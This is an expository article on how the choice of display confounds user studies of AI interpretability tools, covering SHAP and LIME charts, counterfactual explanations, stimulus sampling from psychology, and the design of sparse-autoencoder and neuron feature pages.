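# How interface design affects measured usefulness in studies of AI interpretability tools

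## What interpretability tools show and how their usefulness is tested

An interpretability tool gives people information about how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. People need these tools because the most accurate models are often too complicated to read directly. A credit-scoring model may combine hundreds of decision trees, and a language model may contain billions of adjustable numbers. Developers use interpretability tools to find faults in their models, auditors use them to look for unfair treatment, and someone who was denied a loan by an automated system may want one to find out why.

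Any interpretability tool has two parts. The *method* is the procedure that computes information about the model. The *presentation* is how that information reaches the user, which covers what the designer selects, how it is drawn, what the user can manipulate, and when it appears. Researchers judge a tool's usefulness by giving it to people and measuring what they can do with it. Because people can only use a method through some presentation, the score depends on both, and a study that shows each method in only one way cannot separate their effects.

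Only 22% of explainability tools come with a user study of comprehension, according to a finding cited in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), a study of charts that explain loan decisions.

### The main kinds of tool

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. For a loan, it might show that low savings raised the estimated risk by 0.07 and a small loan amount lowered it by 0.06. Two especially common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. For images and text, designers usually colour each pixel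 or word by its score to produce a heatmap.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the model to decide differently. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Such a statement applies only to the specific change it describes, but readers tend to infer more from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical applicant who learns that raising an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000 would reverse a refusal. The applicant plans to save the money over two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older makes no difference. With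 a complicated model, either assumption can be wrong.

Prototype explanations point to similar cases. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused their loan because their profile resembles those of other applicants it refused.

Other tools examine what happens inside the model. Concept explanations start from an idea that people already have. A researcher might pick "stripes", collect images with and without them, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from a network's internal activations. A further calculation can estimate how strongly stripes push the network toward the answer "zebra". This step is needed because, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a probe can find information in a network without showing how the network uses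 it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the network being studied as a few active features out of many. Part of the motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a problem that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nobody names the concepts in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, typically by reading the passages on which it is most active. Sawant and Krejčí give an example using a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. On a sentence about Michael Jordan, one feature may stand for Jordan and another for sport, and the two may combine into a third for talk about basketball.

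A circuit is a set of connected model components said to carry out a particular computation. One well-known example involves induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again later, one part of the circuit directs attention to the word that followed the first "Aunt", another copies that word forward, and the model predicts "Sally". Users usually see a circuit as a diagram of nodes and arrows.

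### One refused loan, from the model to the decision

A loan refusal illustrates the steps between method and decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of how legal experts assess explanations, uses a model trained on German credit records. The model gives each applicant a risk score, and the bank grants credit only if the score is below 0.50. The average score is 0.30, but one applicant scores 0.68, so the bank refuses the loan.

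SHAP splits the gap of 0.38 into a contribution from each feature. The two end points in the table below come from the study, but the contributions between them are invented for illustration and assume an applicant described by twenty features.

| Feature | Contribution to risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | 0.30 |
| No checking account | +0.17 | 0.47 |
| Unemployed | +0.09 | 0.56 |
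| Savings under €100 | +0.07 | 0.63 |
| Small loan (€1,282) | −0.06 | 0.57 |
| Repayment over 24 months | +0.05 | 0.62 |
| Earlier credits repaid on time | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Fourteen other features together | +0.10 | 0.68 |

To see where a number like +0.17 comes from, suppose the model had only the first two features. The expected score is 0.30 if neither is known, 0.45 if we know only that the applicant has no account, 0.37 if we know only that the applicant is unemployed, and 0.56 if we know both. The missing account therefore adds 0.15 if it is considered first and 0.19 if it is considered second, and SHAP takes the average, 0.17. Unemployment adds 0.07 or 0.11, for an average of 0.09. The two contributions add up to 0.26, the difference between 0.30 and 0.56. Lundberg and Lee call the requirement that the parts add up to the prediction "local accuracy". With twenty features there are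 more than two quintillion possible orders, so software applies the same principle using shortcuts and approximations.

This calculation already depends on several choices. To find the expected score when a feature is unknown, the software can fill in values from applicants in general, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the features already known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two procedures agree in general only if the features are independent of each other, which savings and employment are surely not. If the comparison group included only approved applicants, the starting point would no longer be 0.30 and the contributions would have to account for a different gap. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into ranges can also change how important age appears. These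 choices are part of the method because they determine the numbers before anyone decides how to show them.

A designer first chooses which of the twenty numbers to show, and might keep only the three largest because twenty are a lot to read. These three add up to +0.33 and bring the total to 0.63, which is 0.05 short of the actual score. All three count against the applicant, so the small loan and the good repayment record, the two named points in the applicant's favour, are left out even though the method found both. Keeping four features would bring one of them back. A designer can also add a bar for "all other features", which in the four-feature version would be +0.11, the second longest on the chart. In a SHAP chart for one credit applicant in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), the bar for the remaining features was the longest of all.

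*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to draw feature contributions. A bar chart starts every bar from the same zero line. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the previous one ended, so a reader can follow the sum from 0.30 to 0.68. A force plot lines up the positive and negative contributions on either side of the prediction. The designer also chooses which outcome to plot. *The explanation dialogues* shows the same refusal as risk rising from 0.30 to 0.68 and as creditworthiness falling from 0.70 to 0.32, which reverses the sign of each contribution without changing the information.

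The designer may then make the bars clickable. A click might reveal the applicant's exact savings, or it might let the user change the savings and run the model again. The second option gives the user information that the fixed chart does not contain, so a comparison between the two versions would lack informational parity, meaning that the conditions would differ in content as well as form. Rerunning the model also shows how a change would affect the score. SHAP values do not show this, though a user who sees +0.17 beside "no checking account" could easily conclude that opening one would cut the score to 0.51. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a conversational system for explaining scores to applicants, warns in its description of its SHAP chart that the chart explains the current score and does not predict the result of a change.

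The last design choice is when to show the chart. A loan officer reviewing the refusal may see the chart with the application, or only after recording an initial judgement. The officer then upholds or overturns the refusal. If the decision is bad, the fault could lie in the SHAP values, the choice to show only three features, the way the chart was drawn, or the officer's reading of it, and researchers cannot tell which from the decision alone.

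### What studies measure

Objective understanding is the share of questions about a model's behaviour that a user answers correctly. These questions vary considerably in difficulty. Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed toward yes or no. Participants can often read such answers off the chart, so a clear chart may be enough for a high score. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used twelve questions, four of each type. Participants chose the change most likely to get an application approved, predicted the decision on a new application, and picked the attribute where a slight change would be most likely to turn an approval into a rejection. Answering these questions also requires some reasoning about cases the chart does not show.

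Some studies test only whether users can predict the model's output, the second of those question types. Making good decisions is a different skill. *The explanation dialogues* includes an applicant whom the model wrongly classed as high-risk. A user who understands the model will predict that refusal, but must overturn it to make a good lending decision. Studies of joint decisions therefore score the final choice of person and model together against the true outcome. They need a demanding comparison, because an officer who copied the German credit model on its test cases would match its 81.5% accuracy without reading any explanation.

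Finding a planted fault comes closer to what auditors do. The experimenters build a fault into a model, such as dependence on a feature that should be irrelevant, and count how many participants find it. They know the right answer in advance, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Kaufman and colleagues used a fault that arose by itself. They trained their model on census data in which 31% of men but only 11% of women counted as receiving loans, added no correction, and asked participants whether the model seemed to include discriminating factors.

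Time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a slow answer can result from a confusing chart or a careful reader. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. VanNostrand and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I trust the decisions made by the algorithm." High trust in a faulty model is a bad result, so a trust score means little unless one knows how good the model is. Self-reported understanding also comes from ratings, and it is only a loose guide to objective understanding. In Kaufman and colleagues' data, the correlation between the two was 0.33.

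### How studies compare tools

In a between-subjects design, each participant uses one version of the tool, and the researchers compare groups. Random assignment keeps the groups similar on average, but people differ widely in skill, so each group has to be large. In a within-subjects design, every participant uses every version. This removes most of the differences between people, but practice with the first version may help with the second, so researchers vary the order. Collaris and colleagues combined the two designs. Each participant saw two of the three SHAP charts, for two houses whose prices a model had predicted, and the researchers varied the order of both the charts and the houses. They could then compare groups on the first chart each person saw, where practice with an earlier chart could not affect the results.

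When planning the study, they calculated that they would need about 288 participants to detect a medium-sized difference between three charts, and about 100 more for each further condition. Needing so many participants is one reason to test a method in a single presentation, a pairing known as a *bundle*.

A factorial design crosses two or more factors so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. VanNostrand and colleagues crossed two types of counterfactual with three presentations. The first type gave one exact value for each feature. The second gave a range for each feature, and any combination of values within those ranges would secure the loan. Participants saw these as a table of numbers, as sentences, or as marks on number lines. The study divided 252 participants among the six resulting versions. Within each type, the three presentations carried the same counterfactual information,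 so any difference between them would have to come from the form. A factorial design can also detect moderation, where the size of one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Suppose SHAP beat LIME by ten percentage points when both were shown as bar charts, but the two tied when shown as tables. Whether a study using only one format found SHAP better would then depend on which format it used.

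A control condition shows how well people do without the thing being tested. In studies of explanations, the control group usually sees only the model's prediction. Without such a group, a good score may reflect common sense about loans, or luck. Some of the questions VanNostrand and colleagues used had three options, so guessing would give the correct answer a third of the time. A stricter control is a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model, such as a bar chart with random lengths. If people do as well with random bars as with SHAP values, the SHAP values did not improve their performance. Neither VanNostrand and colleagues nor Collaris and colleagues included a group without an explanation, so their experiments can rank displays against each other but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation.

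## Why one display per method cannot settle which method is better

Suppose researchers show SHAP values to 100 people as a bar chart and LIME values to another 100 people as a coloured table, and the SHAP group answers more questions correctly. If the gap is large enough, another study of the same two tools would probably find it again. Even then, the results would not show that SHAP is the better method, because the displays differed too.

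The problem is easier to see as a sum. Measured from the overall average, each person's score has four parts:

*score = method effect + presentation effect + interaction + user noise*

The method effect is what a method adds on average across all the displays a designer might give it. The presentation effect is what a display adds on average across methods. The interaction is the extra that one particular method gains or loses in one particular display, and it is the term that produces moderation. User noise covers skill, attention and luck. Random assignment and large groups shrink the noise and leave the other three terms alone. When the researchers subtract the LIME average from the SHAP average, they therefore get

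*difference in method effects + difference in presentation effects + difference in interactions*

plus a little leftover noise. A lead of eight percentage points might consist of eight points for the method and nothing for the rest. It might equally consist of minus four for the method, ten for the bar chart, and two because SHAP happens to suit bar charts. The study yields a single difference, and no statistical analysis can split it into three. A tie is no easier to read, since a better method in a worse display can tie with a worse method in a better one.

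### A comparison of seven kinds of explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, recruited 286 people to answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters. One question asked which season would suit a hiker who dislikes bugs and heavy rain and whose allergies flare up when flowers bloom. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and 5 of its 14 suggestions in the main task were wrong. Seven groups saw an explanation beside the suggestion, and an eighth saw none. Everyone then used a 30-item questionnaire, with possible totals from 30 to 210, to rate how understandable and usable the agent's explanations were.

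| Condition | What participants saw | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A sentence on what would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to win | 177 |
| Case-based | Three short earlier examples with their answers | 172 |
| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Feature importance | A table of relevance scores | 167 |
| Crowd-sourced | A sentence giving the percentage of experts who chose the answer | 166 |
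| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true/false checks | 164 |
| No explanation | The suggestion alone | 158 |
| Probability scores | A table with a probability for each answer | 145 |

Silva and colleagues tested each kind of explanation in only one form, with counterfactuals as sentences and the decision tree as a flow chart. Their results therefore don't settle whether developers should build counterfactual tools and avoid confidence scores, which is roughly what they recommend. The researchers also wrote every explanation by hand to keep the quality high, so the experiment compares kinds of content rather than methods in the strict sense. Silva and colleagues suggest repeating it with real algorithms.

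The two rows that report confidence are the most useful here. The table might give 85%, 10%, 5% and 0% for the four answers, where the sentence would report that 85% of experts agreed on the suggested one. The sentence scored 21 points higher, or 0.71 standard deviations. The two displays did not give quite the same information, although Silva and colleagues call the quantitative information identical. The sentence leaves out three of the four numbers and mentions experts, whose agreement is a reason to accept the suggestion that a bare probability does not supply. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the grammar, the omission or the experts raised the score. Still, a researcher who had tested only the table would have ranked confidence information last, 13 points below no explanation, while one who had tested only the sentence would have put it 8 points above no explanation and level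 with feature importance.

Feature information also appeared both as a sentence and as a table, but there the sentence beat the table by only 3 points. An interaction could explain why the gain was 21 points in one case and 3 in the other, but the evidence for one is weak. If the eight groups were of equal size, the 18-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could easily account for it.

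Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between conditions in accuracy, completion time or willingness to accept the agent's advice. The design also cannot establish that displays affect how people feel about an explanation but hardly affect how well they perform, partly because each group had only about 36 people and partly because opposite effects of content and form could also produce equal scores. In a supplementary analysis, people with the flow chart agreed more with the agent's wrong suggestions than people with the table of feature scores did (averages of 10.8 and −13.7, with negative numbers meaning disagreement). Silva and colleagues treat this analysis with caution because it uses a single rating question. The chain of true/false checks may have been persuasive, or any tidy diagram might have been. Testing the same three checks written as a sentence would have helped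 to distinguish these explanations.

### A worked example

A small calculation gives a sense of how much this should worry someone reading a study with a clear winner. Suppose users' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and 100 users try each method. Each method's average then has a variance of 1/100, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/100 and a standard error of √(2/100), or about 0.14. An observed difference of 0.4 is about 2.8 standard errors. Researchers usually treat anything beyond about 2 as significant, so they would report that one method beat the other.

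Now suppose that a designer could reasonably have displayed each method's output in many ways, and that the average score varies across these displays with a standard deviation of 0.3, which covers both the presentation effect and the interaction. Each method gets one display, chosen independently of the other's. All 100 users of a method see the same display, so its effect does not average out across them. The variance of each method's average becomes 0.3² + 1/100 = 0.10. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.45, so the same difference of 0.4 is only 0.9 standard errors.

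Recruiting more people barely helps, because the number of users affects only the 1/100 term. With 10,000 users per method, the standard error would still be 0.42. Adding displays helps more, because the 0.3² term is divided by the number of displays. With four displays per method and 25 users on each, the variance of a method's average is 0.09/4 + 1/100 = 0.0325, and the standard error of the difference falls to 0.25 with the same 100 users per method.

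| Design, with 100 users per method | Standard error | A difference of 0.4, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Display variation ignored | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| One separate display per method | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Four separate displays per method | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Nine separate displays per method | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| One display, shared by both methods | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| Four displays, shared by both methods | 0.21 | 1.9 |

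Larger studies can make the problem worse. If two methods are equally good, a researcher who uses the conventional test expects to declare a winner by mistake 5% of the time. If each method has its own single display, the numbers above give a rate of about 54% with 100 users per method and about 84% with 1,000. The rate rises because a larger study is more likely to detect a difference between the displays, which the researcher then credits to the methods.

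The figure of 0.3 is an assumption that cannot be checked with only one display per method. If displays vary by 0.3, the difference between two displays picked at random has a standard deviation of 0.42, so a gap like the 0.71 between the two confidence displays would be fairly large but unsurprising. That gap was in ratings, however. Displays may vary less in accuracy, where Silva and colleagues found no significant differences. If they vary by 0.1, the standard error would be 0.20, and the difference of 0.4 would just about reach significance. Whether the result stands therefore depends on how much displays vary, which has to be estimated from outside the study.

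The last two rows of the table cover the case where both methods use the same displays. If SHAP and LIME values both appear as bar charts, the presentation effect of bar charts is in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The interaction between method and display remains, because the same chart can suit one method better than the other. A chart with room for three bars works for a method that concentrates its scores on three features, but it cuts off much of the output of a method that spreads them over twenty. The table assumes that half of the display variance is presentation effect and half is interaction. If it were all presentation effect, sharing displays would bring the standard error back down to 0.14, and if it were all interaction, sharing would not reduce it at all. Methods can also share a display only if their outputs are similar. SHAP and LIME both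 produce one number per feature, but a counterfactual does not fit into a bar chart of those numbers.

Giving every group the same information does not remove the presentation effect, because displays can still differ in how much work they require from the reader. In the loan example, a plain table of the starting score and the contributions contains the same information as a waterfall plot, but the reader has to add up the numbers. If many readers skip this step, the table group will do worse on questions about the running total.

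### Stimulus sampling in psychology

Psychologists have known a general version of this problem for decades. An experimenter who wants to compare two categories, such as male and female speakers, has to pick particular speakers, and any difference in the results may be due to those individuals rather than the categories. The usual remedy is *stimulus sampling*, the use of several instances of each category. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) traces the argument to a 1964 paper by Coleman and credits Clark's 1973 critique of statistics in language research with making it influential. Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that when researchers ignore variation between stimuli, their results extend to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli, which for interpretability tools would mean exactly the same displays.

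Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, go further and argue that using one stimulus per category is a confound, not just a limit on generalization. In their view, such an experiment has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. Their best evidence comes from research on whether jurors believe children. Some experiments had found child witnesses less credible than adults, some had found no difference, and some had found children more credible. Most had filmed one child and one adult reading the same script. Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven mock jurors rate each of them. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. Differences between the individuals filmed are therefore enough to explain why the earlier experiments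 disagreed.

Conflicting results about explanation methods could arise in the same way if one team's heatmap beats another method's chart and the next team's heatmap loses to it. Wells and Windschitl also describe an easily overlooked error: a study can find a significant difference in the wrong direction. Suppose adults are more credible on average, but the credibility ranges of children and adults overlap by half. A randomly chosen child will then be more credible than a randomly chosen adult about 11% of the time, or nearly 23% if the overlap is 71%. Adding jurors makes such a reversal more likely to reach significance. In the worked example above, a method with a true advantage of 0.2 would lose nearly a third of the time even with unlimited users, if display effects follow a normal distribution.

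A whole literature can rest on an unlucky choice of stimuli. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of research on "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all of that research used a single set of stimuli that later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating the experiments with new participants but the same stimuli would have reproduced the mistake.

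Part of the difficulty is the way researchers write. Wells and Windschitl asked psychologists and students to list the flaws in a fictional study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. When the description referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% of the faculty members pointed out that the study should have used more men and women. When it called them Frank and Judy, 63% did. Papers on interpretability tools also tend to use general labels. "SHAP outperformed LIME" sounds like a finding about methods, but readers would wonder about the chart if the sentence were "the SHAP bar chart outperformed the LIME table".

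It is less clear how far the statistical remedy applies to displays. Wells and Windschitl doubt that two or three stimuli per category are enough, and later papers have called for dozens or even hundreds. Nobody has hundreds of displays, and designers do not draw them at random from a population, so the standard deviation of 0.3 represents our ignorance of how other sensible designs would have performed. Simonsohn rejects the aim of sampling stimuli so that results generalize to other stimuli. In Simonsohn's view, five to ten carefully chosen stimuli are often plenty, and it matters most whether their results agree, because a disagreement can expose a confound or a moderator.

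An average can hide large effects that run in opposite directions, as Simonsohn's reanalysis of a posture study shows. Students chose partners for a task from photographs, and on average they chose Black partners about equally often in expansive and constricted poses (23% and 22%). The original conclusion was that pose made no difference for Black partners. But an expansive pose raised the rate for some of these partners and lowered it for others, by an average of 12.7 percentage points. An explanation method could likewise help in one display, hurt in another and appear useless overall. An interface designer would learn much more from the separate results than from the average.

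### When the whole tool is the right thing to test

A good objection to this argument is that people only ever use a method through some presentation. If a chart improves a loan officer's decisions, it is useful, and it makes no practical difference how much of the improvement came from SHAP and how much from the chart's design. On this view, presentation is part of the treatment, and calling it a confound misunderstands what an explanation is. Some definitions support this view. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) quotes one that begins by calling an explanation "a presentation of (aspects of) the reasoning" of a model.

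The reply is right for a decision about deployment. A bank choosing between two finished products should test them as they are, with its own officers and its own kind of loan. Displays that neither product has are irrelevant to this choice, so the standard error should exclude variation between possible displays, which makes it 0.14 in the worked example. The same difference of 0.4 is then strong evidence that one product is better than the other, though it remains weak evidence about the underlying methods.

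A single bundle can also support a claim that something is possible. In *On effects that do occur*, Brauer and Kennedy distinguish effects that do occur from effects that can be made to occur, and hold that research on either can be worthwhile. If people with a SHAP chart outperform people with a placebo chart of the same design, that one display is enough to show that SHAP values can be made to help. A negative result is much less informative, because the chart may present useful numbers in an unhelpful form. It counts against the method only to the extent that other reasonable displays would have failed too.

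The reply does not cover the claims that researchers most often want to make in method papers. A developer building a new interface needs to know which method will work better in it, and a laboratory deciding which family of methods to improve needs to know which one provides more useful information. Neither will use the displays from the original experiment. Even the bank's result may not last, because the vendor may redesign the dashboard next year while keeping the same method.

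A researcher could reasonably try to compare each method at its best, using the display that suits it, such as a sentence for a counterfactual and a bar chart for SHAP. This changes the question to which method has the best achievable tool, and the researcher then has to show that the displays were the best available. The developers of a new method have probably spent months refining its display and may have taken the competitor's from a software package's default settings. Wells and Windschitl warn of a related problem with choosing examples that seem typical. Someone testing whether rock music disturbs learning more than classical music might compare the Rolling Stones with Beethoven, when both are closer to the ideal of their category than to its average. A polished display could likewise be better than is typical for its method, and a default one worse.

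### How often studies vary the display

Surveys of this field suggest that few studies can support claims about more than a method and its display together. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, for work on explainable AI from 2000 to May 2022. They kept 53 publications that involved human participants. Of these, 46 presented an interface, and 40 explicitly stated what the interface needed to show or do, such as displaying several explanations side by side. However, a list of requirements gives much less detail than another team would need to rebuild the display.

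Only one of the 53 publications evaluated the interface itself. It examined what happens when designers add context to feature-importance explanations and let users explore them. Nearly all the others evaluated the whole system. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if users say they are satisfied with a whole system, researchers can hardly tell which component satisfied them. The outcome measures add to the difficulty, since 60% of the publications measured qualities such as trust, satisfaction or effectiveness, while 30% measured what users could do with the system.

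Visser and colleagues reviewed studies of trust in AI and reached a more encouraging count. They separate the content of an explanation from its presentation, and they list ten studies that tried to measure the effects of interface design. One compared grid, tree and graph layouts for the same type of example-based explanation, and another varied how human the system seemed. The other eight varied both the format and the combination of explanations shown, so in at least some of them users probably received different information as well as a different design. Across the survey, 45 papers used text and 28 used images or charts, but we cannot tell from these totals which works better, because the papers also differed in their models, tasks and users.

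The surveys do not fully agree on what counts as testing an interface. Both include a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, but only Visser and colleagues list it among those that varied the interface. The number of such studies is therefore uncertain, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed work in machine-learning venues outside their archive. Visser and colleagues also found that most papers did not clearly specify the underlying model, often because the researchers had simulated it. Simulating the model gives researchers full control over what users see, which is useful for comparing displays, but they cannot use it to measure how well any particular explanation method works.

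## Choosing what to show: neuron, feature and circuit tools

Tools for inspecting a model's internals leave out nearly all the available data, whereas a SHAP chart for one loan might leave out seventeen of twenty numbers. A sparse autoencoder can have 16,384 features or more, and each may respond to thousands of passages. Someone trying to learn what a feature represents will usually read ten or twenty of those passages, and the software's designer decides which ones. This choice affects only the presentation, not the feature itself, but it can determine whether the feature looks like a clear concept or a jumble.

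### Building a feature page

Most users encounter a feature on a page devoted to it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes how SAEfarer, a tool for studying language models that sort text into categories, builds such pages. The paper's example model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Internally, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 768 numbers, which a sparse autoencoder rewrites using 6,144 features, with at most 8 active on any one token. SAEfarer runs articles through the model and records how strongly each feature activates on each token. It then builds the page from these records, in steps that most such tools share.

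| Step | What the designer chooses | How the choice can change a user's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Which texts to run through the model | A feature for chess openings looks dead in a set of football reports |
| Choose examples | The strongest responses, or a spread from strong to weak | The strongest may share a theme that the others lack |
| Trim and highlight | How many words to keep around the active token, and which to colour | The words that set off the feature may lie outside the snippet |
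| Attach a label | Who or what writes it, and where it appears | Someone who has just read "nuclear weapons" will look for weapons |

Some tools report these choices. One page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists the text collection used, the sample size (16,384 passages of 128 tokens) and the feature's density (0.013%). If density is a share of tokens, the feature was active on about 270 of the 2.1 million tokens, so readers can see that its label is based on little evidence.

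Short text snippets caused problems when Kerrigan and colleagues gave SAEfarer to five PhD students. The interface shows the most active token with a few words on either side, but the students often wanted the whole article. Without it, they could not tell whether the model had misclassified an article or the dataset's label was wrong. Pasting a snippet into the tool's test box could also produce a different activation, because the model had originally read the omitted text too. Some students concluded that the sparse autoencoder was poor, partly because they could not reproduce its features' behavior. They may have been right, but short snippets would lead to the same complaint about a good autoencoder. Showing half the students full articles would have helped separate the two explanations.

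Labels add another possible source of error. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking automatically written labels, shows users three labels for each feature, written by three language models, and asks them to decide where a failure comes from. The feature itself is at fault if its examples have no common pattern, and the labelling model is at fault if they have one that the labels miss. For instance, a feature that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" detects spelling mistakes, but a labelling model that considers only topics would find nothing in common. On an ordinary page with a single label, both failures look like an uninterpretable feature.

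### The same neuron in different datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the choice of texts can matter. They studied the neurons, or individual units, of BERT, an early language model, without using a sparse autoencoder. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections and found which ones most strongly activated a given neuron in the final layer.

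For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described characters pulling documents and business cards out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have a confident but incomplete idea of what the neuron does.

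The researchers then examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how the software had picked them. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Most active for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The middle row shows results for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons with no special role in the network. A random direction's top sentences looked meaningful just as often as a single neuron's. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A coherent set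 of ten top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model. A user study could include pages for random directions as a control, much as studies of feature attribution can include bars of random length.

### A feature that looks purer than it is

Even with a single dataset, the strongest examples can mislead. For example, a hypothetical feature might be active on 1,000 tokens, with strengths from 0 to 10. Some of these tokens come from passages about chess, and the rest come from passages about other games, tournaments, or kings and castles.

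| Strength | Active tokens | About chess | Share about chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 6–8 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 4–6 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 2–4 | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 0–2 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |

The ten strongest examples are all about chess, and any sensible user who sees a page of them will call this a chess feature. A page with two examples from each band contains about five chess passages, and a page with ten active tokens picked at random contains two or three. Users of the random page would probably call the feature noise. If researchers then asked what the feature was responding to in a random active passage, "chess" would be right only 26% of the time.

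Real features show the same tendency. One SAEfarer feature responds most strongly to atomic bombs and nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations include troops, an attack reported by Israeli media, and a prime minister returning to politics. Another feature's strongest activations are about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones include *Star Trek*, an aircraft carrier called Enterprise, and a passage in which someone "shuttled". To avoid relying on the strongest activations, Kim and colleagues divide activations into four groups by strength and sample five examples from each.

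Even a well-spread sample of passages that activate the feature cannot show whether other chess passages leave it inactive. Automated scores for labels therefore also use passages on which the feature is inactive, but these are usually random. Chess is easy to tell from random text, so a label that passes this test might still fail on passages about a similar game, such as draughts.

Whether the top ten is a fair summary depends on how much the model uses the weaker activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a recent language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each time it ran. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, a page can omit them without losing much, and the 26% in the example is too harsh a measure of the page.

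However, that result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured the share of neurons each had to keep on every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. A page limited to the strongest activations may therefore be a better guide to some models than to others.

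### Positive and negative activations

In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the neuron multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running state. An activation of −3 therefore pushes that state in the opposite direction from +3, and a neuron can have different jobs when its activation is positive and when it is negative.

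Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on recipes and strongly negative on court rulings. A page that lists the ten highest activations shows only recipes, so the neuron seems to respond to nothing else. A page that ranks activations by size and ignores the sign mixes recipes with rulings, so the neuron looks incoherent. A page with separate lists for positive and negative activations shows both patterns clearly. Many analyses have used something like the first page. According to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, the focus on large positive values is a carryover from older networks, whose activation function set negative values to zero.

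In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for studying neurons directly, partly by treating their two ends separately. A "pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. If 90% of poles have a single job, between 80% and 90% of neurons have a single job at each end, but many of those may have two different jobs, as the recipe neuron does. Counting only the neurons with one meaning overall would therefore give a lower figure for the same network.

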